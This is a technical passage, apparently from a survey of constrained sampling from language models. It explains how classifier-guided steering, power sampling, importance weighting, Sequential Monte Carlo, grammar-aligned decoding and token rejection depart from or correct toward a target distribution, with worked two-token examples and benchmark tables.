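After A, the normaliser is N(A) = 0.1/0.3 = 1/3, because the classifier's score was three times too high. After B, it is 0.9/0.9 = 1. The weights are therefore 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 for "A, then g" and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for "B, then g". Their average over the samples is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.5, which is Z. Weighting the samples reduces A's share from 25% to 0.05/0.5 = 10%, as the target requires.

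The same calculation applies to other scoring rules:

| Scoring rule | Score of A | Score of B | Texts that start with A | Weight of A, then g | Weight of B, then g | Total variation from σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Exact, halved | 0.05 | 0.45 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Too high after A | 0.3 | 0.9 | 25% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Attribute not yet violated | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
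| Exact, squared | 0.01 | 0.81 | 1.2% | 4.1 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

A rule that only checks whether the attribute is still possible does worst here. Both A and B leave it possible, so the base model's 50% remains. Grammar checks for program code commonly work this way. At each step they remove tokens that would make the code invalid, without accounting for how likely the model is to complete the rest.

### Wrong predictions for unfinished texts

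The halved scores in the table are harmless because only the ratios between competing candidates matter, so a classifier that underestimates every prefix by the same factor still produces the target. That classifier would fail the usual test, which checks, for example, whether the attribute follows in 30% of the cases scored at 0.3. The test is therefore stricter than necessary. It can also be too lenient, because a classifier can pass it on average while confusing the two candidates the method has to choose between.

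Small errors can accumulate over a long text. The KL divergence KL(q‖σ) between whole texts is the sum of the divergences between the next-token distributions at each step, averaged over the prefixes that the method produces. An average of 0.01 nats per token becomes 0.8 nats over 80 tokens. Errors in individual scores can also accumulate. If each score may be wrong by up to 1%, an 80-token text can in the worst case appear nearly five times as often as it should, since (1.01/0.99)⁸⁰ is about 4.95. Independent errors would mostly cancel, leaving the probability of a typical text off by about 10% or less. Systematic errors are worse, for example when a classifier slightly overrates every prefix containing a certain phrase.

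### Training texts that the base model did not write

Even a well-trained classifier can give the score of 0.3 after A. Suppose people who start with A go on to g 30% of the time, while the base model does so 10% of the time. A classifier that learned perfectly from the people's texts would return 0.3, but the correct score for steering the base model is 0.1. A larger network or more of the same data would only bring the classifier's score closer to 0.3.

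This applies to FUDGE's formality classifier, which Yang and Klein trained on sentences written by people. They also gave it only the English text, assuming that formality was conditionally independent of the Spanish meaning. But the Spanish sentence being translated largely determines what can follow a given English opening. Where the assumption fails, the classifier averages over many continuations that the Spanish sentence rules out.

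Training the classifier on the base model's own samples, as FUDGE does for poetry and topics, removes this mismatch but leaves another. Steering leads to prefixes that the base model rarely produces, so the classifier's training data contains few examples of them. It contains almost no rhymed lines in correct metre, for instance. Dai and Du similarly argue that when separately trained models are combined, each has to be accurate where the combination puts its probability, though any one model's training data may contain little from that region.

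Balancing the training data can also distort the scores. Practitioners often do this when an attribute is rare, so that positive and negative examples are equally frequent. Yang and Klein did not balance the data for their metre classifier, though they thought that doing so would probably improve performance. Balancing might well raise the success rate, but it multiplies the odds of the attribute at every prefix by a constant, which changes the ratios between candidates. If a training set for the two-token example contained every text ending in g nine times, the classifier would learn 0.5 for A and about 0.99 for B, and a third of the outputs would start with A. The distortion is small if all the probabilities are low, because multiplying low odds is almost the same as multiplying the probabilities, and a common factor cancels.

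### Cutting the list of candidates

Given enough samples, weights can correct all the errors so far, but they cannot recover a text that FUDGE never generates, such as one with a token outside the 200 that its classifier scores. Yang and Klein name this limit, along with imperfect predictions, as a reason FUDGE cannot guarantee that its output has the attribute.

In the two-token example, suppose the classifier is exact but the method keeps only the most likely candidate for the second token (treating "another token" as a single token). The method still starts 10% of its texts with A, because the classifier accounts for the chance that g follows. But after A, the most likely token is the other one, so g is unavailable and the text fails, which gives it weight zero. After B, the most likely token is g, so the text succeeds and has weight 0.45/0.9 = 0.5. After weighting, every remaining text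 starts with B, although 10% of texts in the target distribution start with A.

A user cannot tell from the successful samples that a tenth of the target is missing, because their weights are all equal, as they would be if the method were exact. The average weight including failures is 0.45 instead of 0.5, but the user would have to know Z to notice. In general, weighting recovers the target restricted to the texts that the method can still write. The remaining total variation distance is the target's probability for all other texts, which can grow quickly with length. If the cut removes tokens holding 1% of the target's probability at each step, then after 80 tokens it has removed about 55% of the target, because 0.99⁸⁰ is about 0.45.

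Cutting can still be justified, because very unlikely tokens are often poor ones and a user may prefer the shortened distribution to the original. The shortened model can then serve as the base model, with its own target distribution. For this to be consistent, the classifier must be trained on texts generated with the same cut. Otherwise its scores still count continuations that the method has excluded, as they did for A.

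### Multiplying the strength

Raising the classifier's score to a power strengthens control but departs from the Bayesian target, which is why Yang and Klein declined to do it. In the table, squaring the scores almost eliminates texts that start with A, yet KL(q‖σ) is only about 0.07 nats, less than for the classifier that was wrong about A. KL(σ‖q) is more sensitive to omissions. It is about 0.13 nats for the squared scores and 0.07 for the wrong classifier, so by this measure the squared scores are further from the target.

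For a yes-or-no attribute, such as whether a text ends in g, the potential φ(x) of a finished text is 0 or 1, so squaring it leaves the target σ unchanged. Squaring the scores affects only unfinished texts, where it penalises openings that leave the attribute uncertain.

When potentials are graded, however, φ(x)² defines a legitimate target that favours high-scoring texts more strongly. Sampling from this target requires averaging the squared potential over a prefix's continuations, whereas squaring the classifier's output gives the square of the average potential. Suppose that one prefix leads to texts with potentials of 1 and 0 equally often, and another leads only to texts with a potential of 0.5. The average of the squares is 0.5 for the first prefix and 0.25 for the second, so the first should get twice as much weight. Squaring the averages instead gives 0.25 for both.

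Users still have reasons to adjust the strength. Dai and Du point out that separately trained energies have no common scale, so combining them requires choosing their relative weights. A higher power can also compensate for a classifier that separates good and bad prefixes too weakly. Squaring the faulty scores of 0.3 and 0.9 gives 0.09 and 0.81, which happens to give A the correct 10%. But a user would already have to know the correct proportions to recognise 2 as the right power. The success rate would not help, because it is 100% here for every power.

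### Multiplying dependent attributes

In the earlier example with the first tokens C and D, both classifiers were perfect, but multiplying their predictions gave 0.25 for C instead of the correct 0.5. The product for D was correct, at 0.36. As a result, FUDGE starts only 41% of its texts with C, compared with 58% under the target.

The error comes from applying the product to unfinished texts. Dai and Du show that multiplying the probabilities of several conditions is correct if the conditions are independent given the finished text x. This holds automatically when x determines whether each condition is met, as a finished line determines whether it rhymes and has ten syllables. The product φ₁(x)φ₂(x) is then the potential for both attributes. But for a prefix, FUDGE should use the average of this product over all continuations, and it instead averages each potential separately and multiplies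 the results. The two calculations give the same value only if the attributes are also independent given the prefix, a much stronger requirement.

Importance weights can repair this error too. If the second token settles both attributes, the weights are 0.61 for texts that start with C and 0.305 for those that start with D. They differ by a factor of two because the product of the predictions for C was half the correct value. Training one classifier on the joint attribute would avoid the error, but each combination of attributes would need its own classifier, with fewer positive examples to train it.

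### Low temperature and the power distribution

The gap between local and global normalisation also appears without any classifier. Lowering the temperature of a language model makes its likely tokens even likelier. At temperature 1/α, with α greater than 1, the model raises each next-token probability to the power α and rescales the results to sum to one. This does not sample whole texts in proportion to p(x)^α, which is the power distribution. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) calls the belief that it does "a common misconception".

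The power distribution is a target σ with potential φ(x) = p(x)^(α−1), and low-temperature sampling differs from it in the same way as before. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the probability of a text under low temperature as p(x)^α divided by the product of the normalisers at each step. The normaliser after a prefix s is the sum of p(t | s)^α over all next tokens t. It is 1 if the model is certain of the next token and close to 0 if many tokens are about equally likely. The product of the normalisers is again the importance weight, so low-temperature sampling favours openings that leave the model uncertain about what follows more than the power distribution does.

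*Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) proves that the total variation distance between the low-temperature and power distributions can come arbitrarily close to 1, even for texts of two tokens. For an example of the construction, let a model start with a 25% of the time and with b 75% of the time. After a, only one second token is possible, while after b there are 100 equally likely ones. The single text that starts with a has probability 0.25, and each text that starts with b has probability 0.0075. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling gives a and b the weights 0.25² and 0.75², so 10% of its texts start with a. The power distribution gives them the weights 0.25² and 100 × 0.0075², so 92% of its texts start with a. The weight of b is 100 times smaller under the power distribution because a text can continue in 100 equally likely ways after b.

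Karan and Du explain that the power distribution raises the probability of each complete continuation to the power α and then adds the results, while low temperature adds the probabilities first and then raises the total to α. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) correct for this difference exactly by multiplying each candidate's low-temperature probability by the sum of p^α over all continuations after that candidate. The two methods agree only at the last token, where there is nothing left to continue.

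This factor, like V, is too expensive to compute, so Ji and colleagues estimate it from sample continuations. Each estimate is right on average, but the next-token probability is a ratio of estimates and therefore biased. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/M for M continuations, and to 1/M² after a standard statistical correction. The method also considers only the most likely candidates at each step, so some texts are again unreachable. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) make a more basic objection in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, which is that the probabilities of continuations hundreds of tokens long differ so much that the largest one dominates the average. In practice, the method then picks the candidate with the most likely sampled continuation, almost regardless of α.

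*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) cites Kempton and Burrell's result that the local version is generally a poor approximation of the global one. People usually use the local version anyway, because it needs only a little arithmetic per token. Whether the difference matters depends on the purpose. Karan and Du proposed the power distribution for mathematics, science and programming problems, on the theory that a model's likeliest complete solutions are more often correct. Their approximate sampler nearly matched models trained with reinforcement learning, and outperformed them on some tasks.

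Talwar and colleagues tested whether answers improve because the samples match the power distribution more closely. They fine-tuned models towards that distribution with α = 4, starting from low-temperature sampling so that training only had to supply the missing factor. They turned off all candidate-list cuts and repetition penalties, which would have altered the distribution. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, which has 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions.

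| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Fine-tuned towards the power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | MATH500 | 39.0 | 63.1 | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | GPQA | 28.6 | 31.4 | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | MATH500 | 73.1 | 75.4 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | GPQA | 35.9 | 35.1 | 41.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 38.9 | 41.7 | 43.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | GPQA | 29.1 | 29.4 | 29.2 |

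The closer approximation helped the instruct version of Qwen on both tests and made little difference to Phi on GPQA. On the base version of Qwen, it produced answers that were far too short. This happened because each normaliser in the formula for the weights is at most 1, so an additional token can lower a text's weight but never raise it. The power distribution therefore favours short texts much more than low temperature does. The local method gave useful answers here because it missed the target. It is uncertain how close the fine-tuned models came to the target, however, because their training loss equals the KL divergence from it plus an unknown constant. The loss shows whether a model is getting closer but not how far away it still is.

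Talwar and colleagues conclude that earlier samplers succeeded by selecting likely texts rather than by matching the power distribution. Zhou and colleagues are more optimistic about better sampling. Their sampler revises a solution at points where the model was uncertain, to make switching between lines of reasoning easier. In most settings, it beat choosing the best of several solutions when both methods generated a similar number of tokens. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because a sampler that explores more widely may just find likelier texts.

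Researchers sometimes accept the local error deliberately. In *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) argue that the power distribution sharpens the wrong quantity, since many derivations can support the same answer. They instead sharpen each answer's total probability over all derivations. An exact token-by-token sampler for this target would again need a sum over all continuations. Arzhantsev and colleagues treat that sum as equal for every candidate, so it cancels. Their method outperformed power sampling on mathematics and programming tests and ran up to 38 times faster on problems that required long reasoning.

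## Correcting token-by-token steering with weights, resampling and rejection

An importance weight shows how far a steering method over- or under-produces a given text. Several algorithms use these weights to bring the samples closer to the target distribution σ. The simplest, importance resampling, works on finished texts:

1. Generate N texts with the steering method.
2. Compute the weight of each one.
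3. Return one of the N, chosen with probability proportional to its weight.

In the two-token example, the classifier that scored A at 0.3 instead of 0.1 started 25% of its texts with A, while the target share is 10%. The weights were 0.2 for texts that start with A and 0.6 for texts that start with B. Suppose N is 2. In 6.25% of runs both texts start with A, so the output does too. In another 37.5% there is one text of each kind, and the third step picks A with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 25%. Altogether, 15.6% of outputs start with A. A larger N brings the share closer to 10%:

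| Texts per run (N) | Outputs that start with A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 15.6% |
| 10 | 10.8% |
| 100 | 10.1% |

The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, but repeating runs of the same size does not reduce it. A thousand runs with N = 2 still give about 15.6%, because each run divides by the total weight of its own two texts. Someone estimating a proportion, rather than obtaining a text, can avoid this by keeping the raw weights of all 2,000 texts and dividing once at the end.

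The number of texts needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with KL(σ‖q), as Loula and colleagues note. If the texts come from the unsteered base model and the attribute is yes-or-no, this divergence is −log Z, so the number needed is on the order of 1/Z, as in rejection sampling. Steering first is worthwhile if it lowers the divergence, but even a good method can leave a large divergence over a long text. At 0.1 nats per token, an 80-token text accumulates 8 nats and requires roughly 3,000 texts, while a 160-token text requires about 9 million.

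### Sequential Monte Carlo

Importance resampling finishes every text before comparing any of them, even those that went wrong early. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model continues "The Fed says" without using words longer than five letters. Blocking only the tokens that break the limit led to "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". The natural next token would complete "mortgage", which is too long, and the permitted tokens have very little probability. The normaliser at this step is therefore tiny, and the text's weight collapses long before it is finished.

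Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) acts on this information as soon as it appears. It grows N partial texts, called particles, in parallel and repeats three steps until all of them are complete:

1. **Extend.** The steering method adds a token to each unfinished text.
2. **Reweight.** The algorithm multiplies each text's weight by the normaliser of that step. If there is also a score that is too expensive to compute for every candidate token, it multiplies by the change in that score.
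3. **Resample.** It draws N texts from the current set, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to their weights, and gives all of them the same weight. Texts with high weights tend to appear several times in the new set, and texts with low weights tend to disappear.

Suppose the rule that only checks whether the attribute is still possible generates ten partial texts in the two-token example, five starting with A and five with B. At the second token, the normaliser is 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. Resampling then gives, on average, one text that starts with A and nine that start with B, the target proportion. In a longer text, generation would continue from this corrected set.

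Resampling adds noise. Even if ten texts have equal weights, drawing ten times with replacement leaves only about 6.5 different ones on average. Loula and colleagues therefore resample only when the weights become uneven, as measured by the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². Five weights of 0.1 and five of 0.9 give an effective sample size of 6.1. Under their example threshold, a third of the number of texts, the algorithm would not resample here. The partial texts should also be at comparable stages. For Python code, Loula and colleagues extended each program by a whole line before comparing it with the others.

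Under mild conditions, the distribution of a text drawn from the final set approaches σ as N grows. For a fixed N, it remains biased for the same reason as importance resampling. Lew and colleagues point out that the mean of the raw weights is again an unbiased estimate of Z, which also leads to bounds on a sampler's distance from σ. The guarantee covers only texts that the steering method can generate.

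The N texts of one run are not independent samples. Copies made by resampling share every token up to the point of copying, so after many rounds all N texts may have the same opening, whatever its probability under σ. With ten particles of equal weight, this typically takes about 20 rounds. The safe way to get 100 independent texts is to run the algorithm 100 times and keep one text from each run.

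Lew and colleagues limit duplication by copying each unfinished text several times, extending the copies separately and then reducing the set to N different texts. They adjust the weights to preserve the guarantee. The remaining texts can still share an opening, but this saves computation because the base model has to process each shared opening only once. They say the total computation is close to that of beam search, which keeps the most likely partial texts at each step.

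The choice of steering method affects how many particles are needed. In one test, Lew and colleagues wanted continuations that were likely under two prompts at once. They drew tokens either from the model's predictions for one prompt or from its combined predictions for both. With appropriate weights, both methods had the same target distribution, but the combined predictions gave better samples for the same number of particles. A good classifier is therefore still useful when weights correct its errors.

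### Choosing the best of n candidates

Best-of-n also spends computation on extra candidates, but it generally targets a different distribution. The exception is when the attribute is yes-or-no, the candidates come from the base model, and ties are broken at random. Best-of-n is then rejection sampling with a limit on attempts. If at least one candidate passes, the output is an exact sample from σ. All n candidates fail with probability (1 − Z)ⁿ.

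When scores are graded, sampling from σ differs from picking the highest-scoring text. Suppose that 1% of a base model's texts have a potential of 1 and the rest have a potential of 0.5. Under σ, the better texts make up about 2% of the total. Best-of-100 returns one of them whenever at least one is among the candidates, which happens in 63% of runs. Choosing among the same 100 candidates in proportion to their potentials returns one in about 2% of runs.

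Dai and Du describe selection among sampled responses as a way to minimise an energy. This suits a user who wants one good answer, but pure optimisation can give odd results. When Lew and colleagues searched for a very likely continuation of "The Fed says", a large beam search returned "no". The model gives this continuation a probability of only about 1 in 125,000, but it is still more likely than any particular long continuation, because the probability of long continuations is divided among so many of them.

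If the candidates come from a steered model, choosing among them in proportion to their scores alone keeps the steering error, so the weights are still needed.

### Seven methods on four tasks

Loula and colleagues measured what each part of SMC contributes by testing combinations of up to four components: a grammar that blocks invalid tokens, a check that is too slow to run on every candidate token, weights that correct for local normalisation, and resampling during generation. This gave seven methods, including the unsteered base model. All methods that draw several texts used ten particles.

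The tasks were:

- **Goal inference:** writing a formal description of a planning goal. The check simulated a known plan and tested whether the result agreed with the goal as written so far.
- **Molecules:** writing drug-like molecules in a text notation. The check tested whether the partial molecule was chemically valid.
- **Data science:** writing Python programs. The check ran the partial program on a test case and looked for errors.
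- **Text-to-SQL:** turning questions into database queries. The check tested whether the columns named in a query belonged to the tables it used.

The base models were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, except in data science, which used Llama 3 with 70 billion. The table shows average scores from 0 to 1, which measure drug-likeness for molecules and correctness for the other tasks. For weighted methods, the score is the weighted average over the particles.

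| Method | Goal inference | Molecules | Data science | Text-to-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Grammar only (local steering) | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Grammar, weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Grammar, weights, resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | – | 0.596 |
| Grammar, check | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
| Grammar, check, weights | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
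| Grammar, check, weights, resampling | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

The data science task has gaps because the model already wrote valid Python reliably, so Loula and colleagues used no grammar there.

Without the compute-intensive check, weight correction raised the text-to-SQL score from 0.559 to 0.597 and the molecule score from 0.189 to 0.228, but made no significant difference to goal inference. With the check, the weights helped text-to-SQL but had no significant effect on goal inference or molecules. The check often mattered more than the weights. Adding it to local steering roughly doubled the score for molecules and more than tripled it for goal inference.

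Resampling produced the largest single change, from 0.083 to 0.401 in goal inference. Weights on finished texts only affect the choice among those ten texts, so they help little if nearly all ten are wrong. Resampling can replace a bad opening with a copy of a better one, which is then continued. In three of the four tasks, the full method did at least as well as the version without resampling while using a tenth of the particles. The computationally heavy checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

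Loula and colleagues also estimated how close each method's output distribution q came to σ, using the quantity log Z − KL(q‖σ). Z is unknown but is the same for every method on a given problem, so a higher value means a smaller KL divergence. In every domain, local steering was significantly further from σ without weights than with them. Resampling brought a further significant improvement in data science and goal inference but not in the other two domains. These estimates came from 100 runs of each method on one problem per domain, the one with median accuracy, so they are weaker evidence about whole domains than the accuracy scores are.

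Correcting the distribution improved accuracy only modestly. Loula and colleagues suggest this may be because local steering distorts formal outputs less severely than natural language, where Lew and colleagues had found striking dead ends. The scoring may also contribute. Two SQL queries that return the same results count as equally correct, so a sampler can produce one of them far too often without losing accuracy, even though KL divergence measures the difference.

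The weights also help indicate which outputs to trust. Loula and colleagues grouped equivalent outputs, added up their weights and correlated the totals with the scores. For the full method, the correlation was 0.79 in goal inference, 0.83 for molecules, 0.37 in data science and 0.81 in text-to-SQL. With only the grammar and its weights, the correlation was 0.14 in goal inference and 0.22 for molecules.

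### Using earlier samples to correct later ones

Rerunning a method normally reproduces its bias because no information carries over between runs. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, proposed an algorithm called ASAp that does carry it over. They first demonstrated this bias with a prompt asking for a binary string that ends in 1. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, produced one about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts any five-digit string starting with 1, but only 00000 among those starting with 0. Outputs now ended in 1 only 30% of the time, because about half began with 0 and could then continue only as 00000.

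Exact sampling requires the probability that the base model completes each prefix grammatically, which is V with "grammatical" as the attribute. ASAp starts by scoring every permissible prefix as 1, as ordinary grammar checking does. After each sample, it works backwards from the end of the text and replaces each prefix's score with the average score of its next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Forbidden tokens count as 0 and unexplored ones as 1. The scores are therefore never too low, and they fall towards V as the algorithm samples more texts.

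In the two-token example, ASAp starts its first text with A half the time. If it does, it lowers A's score from 1 to 0.1, because 90% of the continuations are invalid. The next text starts with A with probability 0.05/0.55, or 9.1%. Once ASAp has also tried B, whose score falls to 0.9, A's share is exactly 10%, the correct value. But if the first text starts with B, only B's score falls, and A's share rises to 52.6%, further from the correct value, until ASAp first tries A.

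Park and colleagues proved that the scores converge to V, and so the samples to σ, as the number of samples goes to infinity. They tested the method by drawing 2,000 samples from Mistral-7B for each of 36 problems: 15 on programs that manipulate strings, 15 on formulas over four-bit numbers and 6 on parsing English sentences. They compared the samples with the target by the average probability that the base model gives to the outputs. The sum of squared differences from the target value fell from 2.26 with ordinary grammar checking to 1.24 with ASAp on the string problems, and from 1.85 to 0.80 on the formulas. On parsing it rose from 0.11 to 0.16, although six problems are too few for a firm conclusion.

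Coming closer to the target did not always produce more correct programs. On one string problem where ASAp converged quickly, it found a correct solution in 1,588 of 2,000 samples, against 12 for ordinary grammar checking. On another, where it converged slowly, it found one 69 times, against 363 for ordinary checking, because local steering happened to favour the most likely outcome. The target depends on the base model, so sampling it faithfully improves the answers only if that model tends to give correct ones higher probability.

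*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains the slow cases by comparing ASAp to sampling without replacement. Each kind of error must occur once before the algorithm can exclude it. This works well if a few errors account for most of the probability of invalid output, but when the number of errors grows exponentially with length, ASAp is not much better than rejection sampling. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* calls the algorithm impractical, citing the thousands of samples it needs before it begins to converge.

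A learned estimate can generalise to new prefixes. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) trains a small correction for each grammar on 1,000 unconstrained completions. Instead of storing a separate score for each prefix, the correction uses a summary of the grammar checker's progress to predict whether the text will stay grammatical. Prefixes with the same summary get the same prediction even if the base model would continue them differently, so some error remains. FUDGE's classifier avoids this restriction by taking the text itself as input, but it is a larger model to train and run.

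### Rejecting single tokens

Exact grammar masking can be slow because a vocabulary may contain more than 100,000 tokens and some checks are too complex to run on all of them. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these checks with an algorithm that draws a token from the base model and tests it. If the token is invalid, the algorithm removes it from the candidates and draws again. In the paper's tests, finding a valid token usually took two or three checks. On a task of writing strings that match a pattern, the algorithm was about 50 times faster than checking the whole vocabulary.

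Rejecting tokens in this way is not the same as rejecting whole texts. The procedure samples exactly from the locally normalised distribution, so by itself it has the same bias as masking, only at a lower price. Correcting the bias requires the normaliser, the total probability of all valid tokens, which the algorithm never computes. Lipkin and colleagues estimate it by continuing to draw, after the first valid token, until they find another. The estimate is

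(1 − r) / (n + 1)

where r is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first valid one, and n is the number of tokens rejected in both rounds.

After A in the two-token example, the valid token g has probability 0.1. The estimate equals 1 in 1% of cases, 0.5 in 9% and 0.05 in 90%. None of these values is correct, but their weighted average is 0.01 + 0.045 + 0.045 = 0.1. SMC's guarantee still holds because it only requires estimates that are right on average, though noisier weights mean more particles are needed for the same accuracy.

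The table compares three of the methods that Lipkin and colleagues tested with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. "Local" is token rejection without weights. "Discard" draws ten complete texts from the base model and keeps the valid ones. "Corrected" is SMC with five particles and estimated weights. Each cell gives the score and the seconds per problem.

| Task | Local | Discard | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
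| Text-to-SQL | 0.569 (1.1 s) | 0.600 (2.8 s) | 0.608 (5.3 s) |
| JSON documents | 0.781 (3.8 s) | 0.845 (6.2 s) | 0.903 (10.5 s) |
| Goal inference | 0.180 (0.8 s) | 0.205 (4.6 s) | 0.528 (2.6 s) |
| Molecules | 0.568 (0.6 s) | 0.539 (2.0 s) | 0.568 (1.5 s) |
| Pattern matching | 0.993 (0.1 s) | 0.781 (0.3 s) | 0.990 (0.4 s) |

Correction nearly tripled the score in goal inference and clearly helped with JSON. In text-to-SQL, it scored four percentage points higher than local steering but took about five times as long. It did not improve results for molecules or patterns. Lipkin and colleagues point out that their checks for these two tasks allow a prefix only if some valid text can follow it, so generation never reaches a dead end.

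The two-token example showed that such a check prevents failures but not distortion. The pattern-matching score only measures whether the string matches, so it would be close to 1 even if the proportions were badly wrong.

### Rewards, lookahead and surface form in 2026

*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies SMC to reasoning, with rewards in place of grammars. It grows 16 partial solutions in blocks of 64 tokens for programs and 512 for mathematics and science. A reward model or a set of tests scores each block. After resampling, the algorithm rewrites the last block of duplicates with low rewards. It then generates two short continuations of both the old and the new version to estimate roughly how each would turn out, and accepts or rejects the rewrite using a Metropolis–Hastings rule, which is designed to preserve a chosen distribution.

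The percentages of correct answers below are for Qwen2.5-7B. HumanEval is a set of short Python programming problems. The version without lookahead follows Lew and colleagues and uses the same rewards.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| Best-of-n | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.2 |
| SMC with rewards | 71.0 | 78.7 | 32.3 |
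| SMC with rewards and lookahead | 79.0 | 87.8 | 38.4 |

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues increased the number of candidates or particles from 2 to 128 on 82 of the HumanEval problems. Best-of-n and SMC without lookahead stopped improving at 73% correct, while the full method reached 94%, using about 144,000 tokens per problem. But best-of-n ranked its candidates by the base model's probability and had no access to the rewards, which for HumanEval came partly from running unit tests, as the benchmark's own scoring does. Comparing the last two rows of the table is fairer, since both methods had the same rewards.

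The results are not evidence that the samples match a particular σ. While extending the texts, the algorithm targets the low-temperature model multiplied by the rewards. It then revises only the duplicates with low rewards, and for these it targets the power distribution multiplied by the rewards. The convergence guarantee for SMC covers a single target, so it does not apply to an algorithm that switches between two. The method may not need such a guarantee if it is used to search for good solutions.

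A small experiment by Arzhantsev and colleagues suggests that removing the local error can make almost no practical difference. Their method samples several lines of reasoning and then uses a locally normalised rule to write one answer that is likely under all of them. They added weights and resampling with eight particles, then compared the resulting programs with those from the uncorrected rule, using Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. The algorithm resampled 2.74 times per problem on average, so the weights did become uneven. Yet of 62 pairs of programs, 41 were identical, 15 differed only in variable names or imports, and the other 6 used the same logic.

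This case favours the uncorrected rule, because the reasoning was already complete when the correction began, and it largely determines which algorithm the program will use. Multiplying the predictions from four lines of reasoning also concentrates the probability on a few tokens. A correction that starts with the first token of the reasoning could change the answer much more.

### When correction is worth its cost

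A first step that takes little compute is to steer a few dozen texts and check how much their weights vary. If the weights are nearly equal, resampling will hardly change the distribution of the texts the method can produce. If one text has most of the weight, a handful of particles is probably too few. Equal weights do not rule out errors missing from the sample, such as a likely opening that the method almost never produces.

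When the base model often satisfies the attribute, plain rejection is hard to improve on. In Lipkin and colleagues' text-to-SQL tests, discarding invalid texts scored 0.600. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) scored 0.608, with overlapping confidence intervals, but took nearly twice as long. In goal inference, where the base model rarely produced a valid text, SMC was faster and far more accurate.

Users who need only one correct answer may do better with a method other than sampling. *GrammarRL* (2026) compares ten-particle sampling methods with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely valid token. On Gloss, one of its tests, none of the sampling methods was meaningfully better than greedy decoding, and full SMC scored 0.236 against greedy decoding's 0.339. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the task with reinforcement learning scored about 0.55 in a single greedy pass. Training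 takes time upfront and has to be repeated for new tasks, but with enough requests it can take less compute than running ten particles for each one.

Correction is most worthwhile when the proportions of the samples matter, for example when they are used to estimate how often a model behaves in a certain way or to build a varied set of test cases. With a single prompt and thousands of samples, pooling raw weights across runs removes the small-sample bias without generating any more text. With many prompts and only a few samples for each, there is little to pool, so the user needs more particles or a better classifier.

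## MuCoLa: sampling whole texts with gradients and noise

Token-by-token methods have to judge unfinished text, and most of their errors come from doing so. A method that starts with a complete draft avoids this problem. It can score the draft with a classifier of finished texts, then revise any word, including the first. MuCoLa, which Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov introduced in 2022 in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, works this way. It starts with random tokens and revises all of them together, for up to 250 rounds.

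MuCoLa uses gradients to decide which tokens to change. Gradients exist only for quantities that vary continuously, and tokens are discrete, so the method works with token embeddings. Every language model has an embedding table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model first looks up the vectors of its input tokens, and the rest of the network takes only those vectors as input. MuCoLa can therefore calculate how a score would change if any number in a vector changed slightly.

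In GPT2-Large, each embedding has 1,280 numbers. Methods such as *COLD Decoding* instead keep one number for every vocabulary entry at every position, or about 50,000 per token. With one classifier as the constraint, Kumar and colleagues could fit texts of up to 500 tokens on a 24-gigabyte graphics card using embeddings, and up to 20 using vocabulary-sized vectors.

### One step of the algorithm

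The user first fixes the number of tokens, L. The algorithm draws L token embeddings at random from the table and then repeats four operations:

1. It feeds the vectors to the base model and the constraint models and computes the energy U, which is low for wanted texts.
2. It computes the gradient of U with respect to each of the L vectors.
3. It moves each vector a short way down the gradient and adds random noise.
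4. It replaces each vector with the nearest embedding in the table, so that the draft is again a sequence of real tokens.

If e stands for the L vectors together, the update is

e ← Proj(e − η∇U(e) + √(2ηβ) · z)

where η is the step size, β sets the amount of noise, z is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise and Proj is the replacement in the fourth operation.

The base model's part of the gradient for each vector comes from both the probability of the token itself, given the words before it, and the token's effect on the predictions for all later tokens. A word near the end of the draft can therefore cause an earlier word to change.

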